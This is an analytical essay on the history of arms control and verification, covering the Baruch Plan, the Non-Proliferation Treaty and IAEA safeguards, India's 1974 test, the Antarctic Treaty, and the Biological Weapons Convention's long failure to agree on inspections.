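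The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would carry out all the dangerous work itself. An activity counted as dangerous if it helped to solve one of the three main problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw materials, turning them into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and building a weapon. The Authority would therefore control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and large reactors, and be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and generate electricity from "denatured" fuel, which contained an additive that made it unsuitable for bombs. Removing the additive would take a large plant and considerable skill. The consultants thought about half of all atomic power would remain under the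 Authority's control.

This made inspection much simpler. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owner claims to be doing. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar approach in a footnote, in which civilian uses are given up to make checking easier. Here, only national governments would give them up, and the world would still have them.

The Authority could not have stopped a government from seizing a plant on its own territory, since it would have had no bombs and at most a token guard. The consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world so that if one country seized those on its soil, others would still have similar ones. They estimated that a country that seized plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. The plan would have given other governments warning and left the response to them.

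### Baruch's version

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his mid-seventies, to present the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, a new body of twelve countries. According to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress (Wu, 1972), the administration apparently hoped his reputation would reassure senators who feared giving away secrets. Baruch kept most of the consultants' scheme but made several changes. After mining executives objected to international ownership of mines, he asked only for "dominion" over raw materials, with the details to vary from place to place. He also thought the public had overestimated denaturing as a safety measure.

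His main change was to add punishment. *The Baruch Plan* (Atomic Archive, 1946) reproduces in full his speech of 14 June 1946, in which he listed five offences, ranging from possessing a bomb to running a dangerous plant without a licence. Serious penalties would have to come from the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto them. Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's consultants all opposed penalties, apparently because they thought them unworkable.

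The plan would take effect in stages. The Authority would first survey and control uranium, then take over the production plants, and finally receive the secrets of bomb design. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the control system was working. According to Carnegie Endowment (2005), American disarmament would follow once the Authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb. Baruch gave no date for this. The consultants had pointed out that the existing plants would remain on American soil throughout the transition, so the United States would be ahead if the scheme collapsed.

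### The Soviet counter-proposal and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order.

| | American plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | Control of uranium | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| **American bombs** | Disposal once controls work, with no date | Destruction within three months of the agreement |
| **Dangerous plants** | Run by the Authority | Run by national governments |
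| **Inspection** | Free access for the Authority's staff | Left to a committee; later, periodic visits to declared plants |
| **Punishment** | Security Council, without a veto | National laws, and a Security Council that keeps the veto |

On 31 December 1946 the Commission approved a report based largely on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. OSTI, the information office of the US Energy Department, considers the plan dead by early 1947, but the talks continued. The Commission produced a second report in September 1947 and admitted deadlock in a third in May 1948. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed all three in the Security Council. In the autumn the General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding, endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6. The talks stopped in November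 1949, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test.

### Why the plan failed

Each government wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Under the American timetable, the Soviet Union would have given up control of its uranium at the start and gone years without a bomb while the United States could keep making them. Under the Soviet timetable, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building its own. The United States had also sent most of its wartime army home, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces. Truman told Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

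A timetable that tied each Soviet concession to the destruction of some American bombs might have been fairer, but the early steps were hard to match. A uranium survey meant letting foreign geologists travel around the Soviet Union, while the United States had only to explain some theory. The two sides would also have been unequal at the end, because the United States would still have had the engineers who had built the bomb. American negotiators made matters worse by never defining the conditions under which they would disarm. Less than a month into the talks, the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini, in the Pacific.

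The veto attracted the most attention. Time reported that delegates were privately calling Baruch's clause "unrealistic" soon after his speech. The clause also contradicted earlier American policy. When the great powers drew up the United Nations Charter, the American government had wanted a veto because it would not let others order its troops into battle. The Soviet Union had another reason to care about voting rules, because it could expect to lose most votes in an organisation where the United States had far more friends.

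But removing the clause would probably not have saved the plan. Gromyko also rejected international ownership as "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said the proposed inspections were incompatible with national sovereignty. Nor would the clause have achieved much in practice, because punishing a great power for building a bomb might have required a war, and governments would have decided whether to fight based on the likely consequences, regardless of the UN vote.

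Wu, following the historian Bernhard Bechhoefer, thinks Baruch missed a chance to compromise in 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed letting the control body decide some matters by majority vote. The proposal was worth exploring, because it would have moved the argument from punishing states to running the Authority. But blaming Baruch is odd, because by Wu's own account he had resigned after the vote in December 1946.

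Secrecy was a more serious obstacle. Foreign staff in the Soviet Union would have seen how much the war had weakened it and what was worth attacking. Wu suspects that some Americans saw opening up Soviet society as a benefit in itself, which would have made Soviet leaders even more suspicious. The United States was also guarding its own secrets and had refused to help even Britain, its wartime partner, build production plants. When the Commission's scientists concluded that control was technically possible, the Soviet member called their findings "hypothetical and conditional", because the Americans had supplied most of the information and left much out.

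Perhaps neither side wanted a deal. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center) examines cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. In November Molotov asked to add international inspection to the Soviet proposal because the Americans were attacking its absence, and Stalin agreed. The change looks like an attempt to win the public argument. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before he had seen any American offer. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up.

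American officials expected their atomic monopoly to last. They estimated that the Soviet Union would take anywhere from five to twenty-five years to get a bomb, so they saw little need for concessions. The Rising Powers Initiative, summarising a book by Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, reports that Truman was at first willing to consider cooperation but found that pursuing it would be political suicide.

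The evidence about Stalin is the strongest reason to doubt that better drafting would have produced an agreement. It is not conclusive, because a leader may start a weapons programme as insurance and stop it if talks succeed, and Gromyko was speaking long afterwards. But neither plan would have given Stalin much reason to stop. The American plan offered no early end to the threat of the American bomb, and his own asked for something Truman could not give. Disagreement over the order of steps and fear of inspection would have been enough to prevent a deal even between more willing governments.

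### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1953 the United States and the Soviet Union had large weapons programmes and Britain had tested a bomb. In December President Eisenhower proposed a much smaller scheme to the United Nations, later known as Atoms for Peace. The nuclear powers would contribute some uranium and fissionable material to an international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. The scheme covered only civilian uses, and no country had to give up weapons or hand over a production plant.

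Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) connects the change to a different idea of nuclear war. Baruch's generation feared that an aggressor could win by destroying cities with relatively few bombs, while the planners of Atoms for Peace worried about the base from which the United States would mobilise for war. An enemy would need many more bombs to destroy that base, which may be why small amounts of material in foreign reactors seemed a tolerable risk. But in 1954 Molotov warned John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, that power reactors would also spread the material for bombs.

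The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957 with both the United States and the Soviet Union as members. Supplier countries preferred to deal directly with their customers, so the agency never became the bank of nuclear fuel that Eisenhower had described. It became important instead for its safeguards, the accounting and inspections it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Soviet Union at first joined India in opposing strict safeguards but came to support them in the early 1960s. By then both superpowers worried about how many other countries might build a bomb, and Moscow worried especially about West Germany.

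This shared interest produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two governments presented identical drafts in August 1967, while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War, and the treaty came into force in 1970. It divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and all others. Nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls for the fullest possible exchange of it. All members also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

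The bargain therefore put the strictest duties on countries without the bomb. The five nuclear powers have voluntarily let the IAEA inspect some civilian plants, but they choose which ones, and their weapons are outside the system. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until it peaked at about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Separate treaties between the United States and Russia later limited their arsenals, and the last of these, New START, expired in February 2026.

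In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They regard non-proliferation combined with rules on use as the only multilateral arrangement for such technologies that has a strong historical precedent. In that precedent, the rivals agreed to limit other countries, which was easier than limiting each other because each superpower gained when a third country did not get the bomb.

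### How safeguards account for material

Safeguards work rather like a bank audit. The operator of a plant measures the nuclear material it holds, records everything that enters or leaves, and reports the figures to the IAEA through its government. Inspectors check the records, take their own measurements, and put seals and cameras where someone might remove material between visits. At intervals the operator stops and takes stock, and compares the result with the books:

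material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If its staff can find only 594 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for. The missing plutonium may be stuck in pipes, the measurements may be wrong, or someone may have taken it.

The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a country could soon turn it into a weapon. For natural or low-enriched uranium, which would need much more work, it aims for about a year.

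Accounting becomes less reliable as plants get bigger. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1% amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such a plant have to take stock more often and rely heavily on cameras, seals and continuous monitoring. The consultants of 1946 expected this kind of difficulty, so they wanted an international body to run the plants.

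A country can also keep perfect accounts at its declared plants and build a bomb somewhere else. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was under safeguards when it hid the nuclear work that inspectors discovered after the Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information, wider access and the right to take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of secret work. Inspectors still see far less of a country than they would have under the Baruch Plan, which would have sent foreigners all over a superpower's territory to look for uranium.

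The boundary between civilian and military use also has a gap. The treaty forbids nuclear explosives but allows other military uses, so a country without nuclear weapons may take material out of normal safeguards to fuel a submarine. Australia and Brazil both plan to have nuclear-powered submarines, and the IAEA has had to work out special arrangements for fuel that its inspectors cannot monitor in the usual way.

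### India's test of 1974

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, and the United States had provided heavy water to run it. India had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes. Indian engineers extracted the plutonium at India's own plant, using a chemical process that the United States had made public under its programme of peaceful cooperation.

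India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", a description that was more plausible then than it sounds now. American and Soviet engineers had studied using nuclear explosives to dig canals and release natural gas, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has an article on sharing the benefits of such explosions. But a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, so the civilian and military versions of the technology were practically the same object and differed only in the purpose the government stated.

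The test is good evidence that when a civilian exemption rests on promises, civilian technology gets diverted to weapons. It is much weaker evidence about safeguards, because India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA was not inspecting the reactor. Accounting might have revealed that India was diverting plutonium to a bomb. But it could not have prevented India from learning how to run reactors and separate plutonium, which was useful knowledge whatever happened to any particular batch of material.

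The main exporters of nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate limits on sales, especially of equipment for enriching uranium and separating plutonium. The rivals were again cooperating to restrain others. Great-power rivalry later helped to loosen one of the group's rules. In 2008 the group exempted India from its usual requirement of safeguards on all nuclear facilities, after strong pressure from the United States, which wanted closer relations with India, partly as a counterweight to China.

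### The Antarctic Treaty

Twelve countries had scientists in and around Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide programme of research. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognised nobody else's. All twelve signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1959) on 1 December 1959, and it came into force in 1961.

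The Antarctic Treaty allows only peaceful use of the land and ice south of 60 degrees south. It forbids military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, as well as all nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Countries may still send soldiers and military equipment to support research, and armed forces often have the best ships and aircraft for the job.

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty leaves the territorial claims as they were. No country gives up its claim by signing, and no country has to recognise another's. While the treaty is in force, nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a country does in Antarctica can strengthen or weaken a claim. Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020) notes that the United States and Russia maintain a "basis of claim", meaning that they have kept the option of claiming territory later. This arrangement reduces concern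 about relative gains, because a rival that builds a new station gets a place to do research but no better legal right to the land.

Each of the original twelve countries, and any later member that does substantial research in Antarctica, may appoint its own inspectors. They have "complete freedom of access at any time" to every part of the continent, including all stations and equipment, and to ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading there. They may also observe from the air. Inspectors remain under the law of their own country, so a host cannot arrest them. Members must give advance notice of expeditions, stations and any military personnel they plan to send. American observers visited Soviet stations as early as 1964.

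The Soviet Union thus accepted a freedom of access in Antarctica that it had called a threat to its sovereignty in 1946. Its leadership had changed after Stalin's death in 1953, but the risk was also lower, because an American walking around a Soviet research station would learn almost nothing about the defence of Moscow. This fits the theory of the transparency-security trade-off well.

The treaty also handles the veto differently from Baruch, who had tried to remove it from punishment, where great powers were least likely to give it up. All the countries with a vote must approve any new measure, so each can veto new rules. But none of them can veto an inspection, because the treaty directly grants the right to inspect and says that this right does not depend on later decisions. The treaty does not provide for any punishment. Members promise to make "appropriate efforts" to stop violations,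 and a dispute can go to the International Court of Justice only if all the parties to it agree.

### How the treaty has fared

By 2023 the Antarctic Treaty had 56 members (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023). It has also led to further cooperation, much as functionalists would have hoped. The National Science Foundation, the American research agency, lists later agreements on seals, marine life and the environment. The environmental agreement, which members signed in Madrid in 1991, bans mining.

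The treaty has survived serious crises. Britain and Argentina fought a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982 but stayed in the treaty and kept attending Antarctic meetings. The last Argentine garrison to surrender was on Southern Thule, an island about 60 kilometres north of the treaty's boundary. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, many delegates walked out of an Antarctic meeting in Berlin when the Russian representative spoke. Russia and Ukraine both have a vote at the treaty's meetings, and neither left the treaty.

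Adopting new rules for Antarctica has been harder than keeping the old ones. Every voting country must agree, so one objection can stop a proposal. In 2022 China blocked special protection for emperor penguins. Members of the separate commission on marine life agreed in 2016 to protect a large part of the Ross Sea, but since then China and Russia have repeatedly blocked other big reserves. These disputes concern conservation and fishing more than war, and some would exist even if the great powers got on well. They still show that compartmentalisation can preserve an agreement while its members struggle to add to it.

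Some members also suspect that Russia is surveying the seabed to look for oil and gas. Russia says the surveys are scientific. Research vessels use similar equipment to study geology and to look for oil, so outsiders can see what a ship is doing and still disagree about why.

### Was anything at stake in Antarctica?

A sceptic would say that the treaty worked because no country much wanted to fight in Antarctica. It had no towns to defend and no industry to capture, and supplying a base through the polar winter would have been extremely expensive. The United States and the Soviet Union could already threaten each other from their own territory and from the sea, so they did not need missiles at the South Pole, and they could test nuclear weapons elsewhere.

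There is a lot of truth in this, but it leaves out the other countries. In 1952 Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay, and the following year Britain dismantled Argentine and Chilean huts on Deception Island. Australia worried about a Soviet base to its south. The superpowers were also interested in Antarctica. In 1946–47 the US Navy sent about 4,700 men there, partly to train for fighting in polar conditions. Without the freeze on claims and the right of inspection, each side might have built bases mainly because it feared that the other would, since a security dilemma can arise even over territory that has no value in itself.

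The Antarctic Treaty probably prevented a small military competition, although nobody can know how far it would have gone. The treaty is poor evidence that great powers will give up something they consider essential. In Antarctica they agreed not to start building military bases, whereas in 1946 the Americans would have had to surrender their most powerful weapon and the Soviets their chance of matching it.

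The military value of Antarctica may also be increasing. Its polar location makes it a good place to communicate with satellites that pass over both poles. Several countries, including the United States, China and Russia, have ground stations there for satellite data or navigation. The same signals can help scientists measure glaciers or navies find their position. The treaty allows inspectors to enter these stations and examine the antennas, but they may not be able to tell who will use the data.

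## The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the longest test so far of a ban on the military use of a dual-use technology. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. No earlier treaty had outlawed an entire category of weapons, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were original members, but the Soviet Union violated the treaty from the start. The convention has never had inspectors. Its members have tried more than once to agree on some form of verification, and were trying again in Geneva in December 2026.

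### What the convention forbids

Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or keep microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, which include medicine and protection against disease. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. Lawyers call the rule on microbes and toxins the general-purpose criterion because purpose and quantity, rather than a list of banned germs, determine what is illegal. A company that makes botulinum toxin for medical injections may keep the minute amounts that doctors need, but it would have difficulty justifying several kilograms.

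The criterion keeps the ban up to date. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of the analyst Richard Guthrie's reports on the convention's meetings, points out that the ban covers even pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. But inspectors cannot see the purpose of the work, so if a government grows anthrax, an inspector who sees only the anthrax cannot tell whether it is for testing a vaccine, which is lawful.

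Quantity is also a less useful guide for inspectors than it is with nuclear material. They can look for 8 kg of missing plutonium because plutonium is slow and expensive to make, but bacteria multiply. If a culture doubles every half hour, one gram becomes about a tonne in ten hours. Real production takes longer and needs large fermenters and a lot of nutrient, but a state with a small sample and a vaccine plant can wait to produce a stockpile until it wants one.

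Article III forbids members to help anyone else acquire biological weapons, and Article IV requires them to enforce the ban within their own countries. Article X gives members a right to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. A fermenter can fall under both Article III and Article X, and members have argued for decades about which should prevail when an exporter has doubts about a customer.

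A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the United Nations Security Council under Article VI. The Council may then investigate, but any of its five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into itself. Baruch had tried to rule out such vetoes in 1946. Nobody used Article VI until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Both denied it. Russia and China voted for an investigation, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

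### Why governments signed without inspections

In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating on biological weapons first and leaving chemical weapons for later, as the entry *Biological Weapons Convention* on Kris Yotam's wiki recounts. Armies had used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War, and several still kept stocks of chemical weapons, so a treaty on both would have been much harder to get. The Soviet Union at first insisted on negotiating on both together.

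President Nixon helped the British proposal in November 1969 by unconditionally ending the American offensive programme, which then cost $300 million a year. American officials had come to see germs as poor weapons because they act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops. The United States could also deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Poorer countries might find germ weapons more attractive, so the American government had reason to want a general ban.

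An early British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged biological attacks. In March 1971 the Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons, but its own draft omitted this provision, as did the final text. American officials doubted that any inspections the Soviet Union might accept would uncover a hidden programme. They were prepared to sign anyway because the United States had already given up its biological weapons. The American government believed that it could accept the worst result in the Stag Hunt, which was being the only state without these weapons.

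Under these terms, the Soviet Union also had little to fear if it cheated, because nobody would inspect its laboratories and the United States had said it would not respond with biological weapons.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after it signed the ban. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and other products for civilian use. Some of its staff did such work, but others bred strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics, or studied how to spread germs through the air. The armed forces also ran their own laboratories in Sverdlovsk, Kirov and Zagorsk.

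Former officials and historians have estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its height, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of an order to mobilise. The programme was far larger than the small units typical of other countries, yet it stayed hidden for many years because a vaccine institute needs the same fermenters, dangerous microbes and sealed rooms as a weapons laboratory.

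The first strong sign that the Soviet Union was violating the ban came in April 1979, when an accident at the military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence suspected the laboratory, and in 1980 the United States asked for an explanation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this believable, since people can catch anthrax from infected meat. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson could not investigate in the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The team found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the same year that the military had caused the outbreak.

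By then Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, had defected to Britain, in October 1989, and exposed the programme. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, defected to the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. Foreign governments had needed more than ten years and a great deal of luck to learn what the Soviet Union was doing, even though the programme had killed dozens of people in a large city.

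### The visits of the 1990s

Britain and the United States took Pasechnik's evidence to Mikhail Gorbachev privately in 1990, partly because they wanted his reforms and the nuclear arms talks to succeed. He agreed to an exchange of visits, and in January 1991 American and British experts toured four Biopreparat institutes. They saw chambers for testing aerosols and more production capacity than they thought a vaccine programme needed. Their hosts said all the work was defensive. The visitors left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme, but the Soviet government could explain away all the evidence they had.

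In December 1991 Alibek travelled with a Soviet team to four sites in the United States. He had believed for years that the Americans were cheating too, but by his own account the trip persuaded him that they had stopped. This is an unusually clear case of an inspection convincing an inspector that the other side was complying, as arms control needs inspections to do. But it came too late to matter much, and the Soviets officially concluded that the Americans still had something to hide.

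Yeltsin banned the offensive programme in April 1992. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that each could visit the others' non-military biological sites, with visits to military sites to follow. The first stage took place in 1993 and 1994. The sites Russian experts chose included plants connected with Pfizer, an American drug company. The US government had built one of these plants during the Second World War to make biological weapons. Pfizer had to admit foreign officials looking for evidence of a crime, and the experience made American drug companies much more hostile to inspections in general.

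The three governments never agreed on rules for the second stage. Russia demanded the same access to American and British military sites that it would give to its own, and wanted to raise past American programmes and sites in other countries. The American and British governments had asked for the visits because of a known Soviet violation, and saw these demands as an attempt to change the subject. Russian generals did not want foreigners in their laboratories, and Yeltsin was either too weak to overrule them or unwilling to. The process had lapsed by the middle of the decade, and the three main Russian military laboratories remained closed to outsiders.

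Each side had reasons for its position. If only Russia had opened its military laboratories, the exchange would have looked like an inspection of a defeated country. But equal access let Russia make the visits a burden on governments and companies that nobody had good evidence against. The United States also had more important business with Russia, such as securing its nuclear weapons, and did not press the matter as hard as it could have.

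### The inspection protocol of 1995–2001

While these visits were failing, the convention's members tried to set up inspections that would apply to all of them. A group of government experts examined 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993 and judged that some of them, used together, could strengthen confidence that members were complying. Members began negotiating a protocol, or supplementary treaty, in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise draft of about 200 pages. It relied on three kinds of measures.

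| Measure | How it would have worked | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Declarations** | Every year, members would report their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories, vaccine plants and some other work with dangerous microbes | To show which sites could most easily support a weapons programme |
| **Visits** | Small teams would make short, announced visits to declared sites, some of them chosen at random | To encourage accurate declarations and clear up doubts |
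| **Investigations** | A member could request an inquiry into a suspected attack, a suspicious outbreak or a suspected site, declared or not | To deal with accusations of cheating |

A new international organisation would have run the system. An investigation of a suspected site would have needed a majority vote of the organisation's executive council, which would have had a limited number of members and no veto for the great powers.

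Suppose that members declare 600 sites and inspectors visit 120 of them at random each year. Any one site has a 20% chance of a visit in a year and a 67% chance of at least one within five years. If inspectors visiting an illegal site notice something wrong one time in four, their chance of catching that site is 5% a year, or about 23% over five years. Random visits have no chance of finding anything at a site that its government never declared.

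The United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention on 25 July 2001. Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, said that it would neither improve verification nor deter a determined cheat. A weapons programme needs little space and no special equipment, so a cheating state could declare its honest laboratories and work somewhere else. Supporters, who included most of America's European allies, replied that nobody had promised certain detection. A state with a secret programme would have to file false declarations year after year and keep them consistent with its trade, its publications and what its scientists might say. It would also face investigations at undeclared sites. Some supporters also complained that the United States had argued for narrower declarations and weaker visits, and was now rejecting the protocol as too weak.

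Mahley's second objection was that inspections would endanger American secrets. Inspectors might learn at a biodefence laboratory which diseases American troops had no protection against, or see a valuable strain or process at a drug company. Supporters pointed to "managed access", under which the host may cover equipment, restrict the route and refuse to answer some questions. Practice visits held by several countries had suggested that this could work. Inspectors had also been visiting private chemical plants, including American ones, since 1997 under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. But chemical companies had supported that treaty, whereas the drug industry mostly opposed this one.

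The United States also thought the protocol would weaken export controls. Some developing countries had wanted to use it to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment. The compromise draft did not go that far and left the decision with each exporter, but the American government feared that procedures for discussing refusals would lead to pressure to approve sales.

The United States did have biodefence secrets to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, assembled a small production plant from commercial parts and planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. Officials said all of it was defensive and legal. It may well have been, but the United States would have objected strongly to the same activities in Russia or Iran.

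The January 1991 visits give a rough idea of how the protocol might have performed. The experts who went to Biopreparat had a defector's description of what to look for but still came away without proof. Ordinary visitors would have done worse. Mahley was therefore probably right that visits would seldom expose a careful cheat. But the protocol would have given members a way to demand access to a suspected site without going through the Security Council, and the United States put nothing comparable in its place.

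The talks worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended them. By rejecting the group's work, the United States implicitly rejected both the chairman's compromise and an older text with the disputed passages still marked (CBW Events, 2022). Some governments wanted to go on without the Americans. They could have produced a protocol, but it would not have covered the country with the world's largest biotechnology industry.

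### A treaty with four staff

The convention had 189 members in September 2025, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Four more states, including Egypt and Syria, had signed but not ratified it, and Israel was one of the few that had done neither. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190 members.

No international organisation enforces the convention. Its Implementation Support Unit, which helps members hold meetings and exchange information, has had four posts since members added one in 2022. The body that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention has about 500 staff. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an introductory booklet with figures from 2024, puts the biological convention's annual budget at just over $2.1 million.

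Members send one another yearly reports in place of inspections. These reports, called confidence-building measures, were introduced in 1986 and cover topics such as high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks and vaccine plants. They are voluntary in practice, and nobody has the job of checking whether they are true. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* records that no more than half of the members sent one in any year before 2021, and that the convention has no formal way to summarise or combine their contents. The number of members sending reports has since risen to a record 113, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit.

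### The working group of 2022

For twenty years after the American rejection, members did not negotiate on verification. In 2021 the American government proposed a group to study measures that might "enhance assurance of compliance", as CBW Events (2022) reports. A conference of all the members created a working group in December 2022, ten months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The group has seven topics, including verification, scientific developments and cooperation under Article X. It must adopt its final report by consensus and deliver it to the next review conference, due in 2027.

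Its draft report would set up two permanent bodies, one to advise members on scientific developments and one to organise help for countries that want to develop peaceful uses of biology. On verification, it would only create another group to hold discussions for 20 days a year. According to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025), that group would probably report in about 2032, and negotiations on actual measures might start after that. The first phase would cost an estimated $4 million to $6 million, or two to three times the current budget.

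Even this modest plan has led to disputes about what to verify. In February 2026 the United States proposed that the new group consider only Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require members to destroy any they have. Many delegations objected. Some wanted to include other prohibitions, such as the one on helping another country get biological weapons. Others wanted to cover "all provisions of the Convention", which would bring in Article X and let them ask whether rich countries were sharing enough technology.

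Members also disagree about whether new measures should be legally binding. The 2022 mandate refers to "possible legally-binding measures". Some delegations say that verification can work only if it is legally binding, while others think that voluntary steps could usefully supplement a binding core. The United States raised questions about the phrase again in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

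### Technology transfer and export controls

The argument over Article X is older than the working group. It is about export controls and has little to do with inspections. The Australia Group, an informal club of mostly Western countries, has coordinated its members' export controls on chemical and biological goods since 1985. The members say that Article III obliges them to refuse a sale that might contribute to a weapon. Iran and a number of developing countries see the refusals as a breach of Article X and a way for rich countries to protect their lead. They want a right to challenge the refusals.

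Both claims have some basis. Iraq bought growth media and bacterial cultures from Western suppliers in the 1980s and used them in its weapons programme. But a country that cannot buy a fermenter also cannot make its own vaccines, and an exporter need not publish its evidence when it refuses a sale. The dispute over atomic energy is similar, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a customer show good faith by accepting safeguards. The ban on biological weapons has no inspectors, so a biology institute in Iran has no equivalent way to prove that it is harmless. Verification might therefore make exporters more willing to sell, though few of the governments involved seem to expect it to.

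Instead, progress on verification has become tied to progress on technology, an example of the linkage described earlier. Delegations have rearranged the draft so that the texts on the science body and the cooperation body mirror each other, since some will not accept the first without the second. In August 2026 the chairman asked India and Norway to find a compromise on sanctions and export refusals. They reported "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone". After the drafters rewrote a paragraph about limits on transfers to repeat what earlier conferences had said, members agreed on it but left part of it open.

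Funding has also caused disagreement. A fund for cooperation would depend on voluntary contributions, and nearly everyone who spoke on the matter was willing to accept them from donors such as the European Union, which is not a member. The United States objected without making its reasons clear.

### How one state can stop the others

The convention's rules of procedure allow votes, but members have never held one, as CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) explains. Most governments do not want to set a precedent because they can imagine being outvoted later. In practice, any member can therefore block a decision. This was supposed to protect everyone's interests, but it gives the most power to the governments that mind failure least.

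The United States used that power in 2001, and Iran used it to weaken the results of the 2016 and 2022 review conferences. Russia used it on the evening of 12 December 2024, when the working group was close to recommending a special conference that would set up the two new bodies in 2025. The Russian delegation argued that the group's mandate required it to finish all seven topics first. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the conference that wrote the mandate, disagreed with this reading, but the objection blocked the plan. The next morning the working group's chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, told the delegates that he had "thought the devil was confined to the details" and now saw it in the room.

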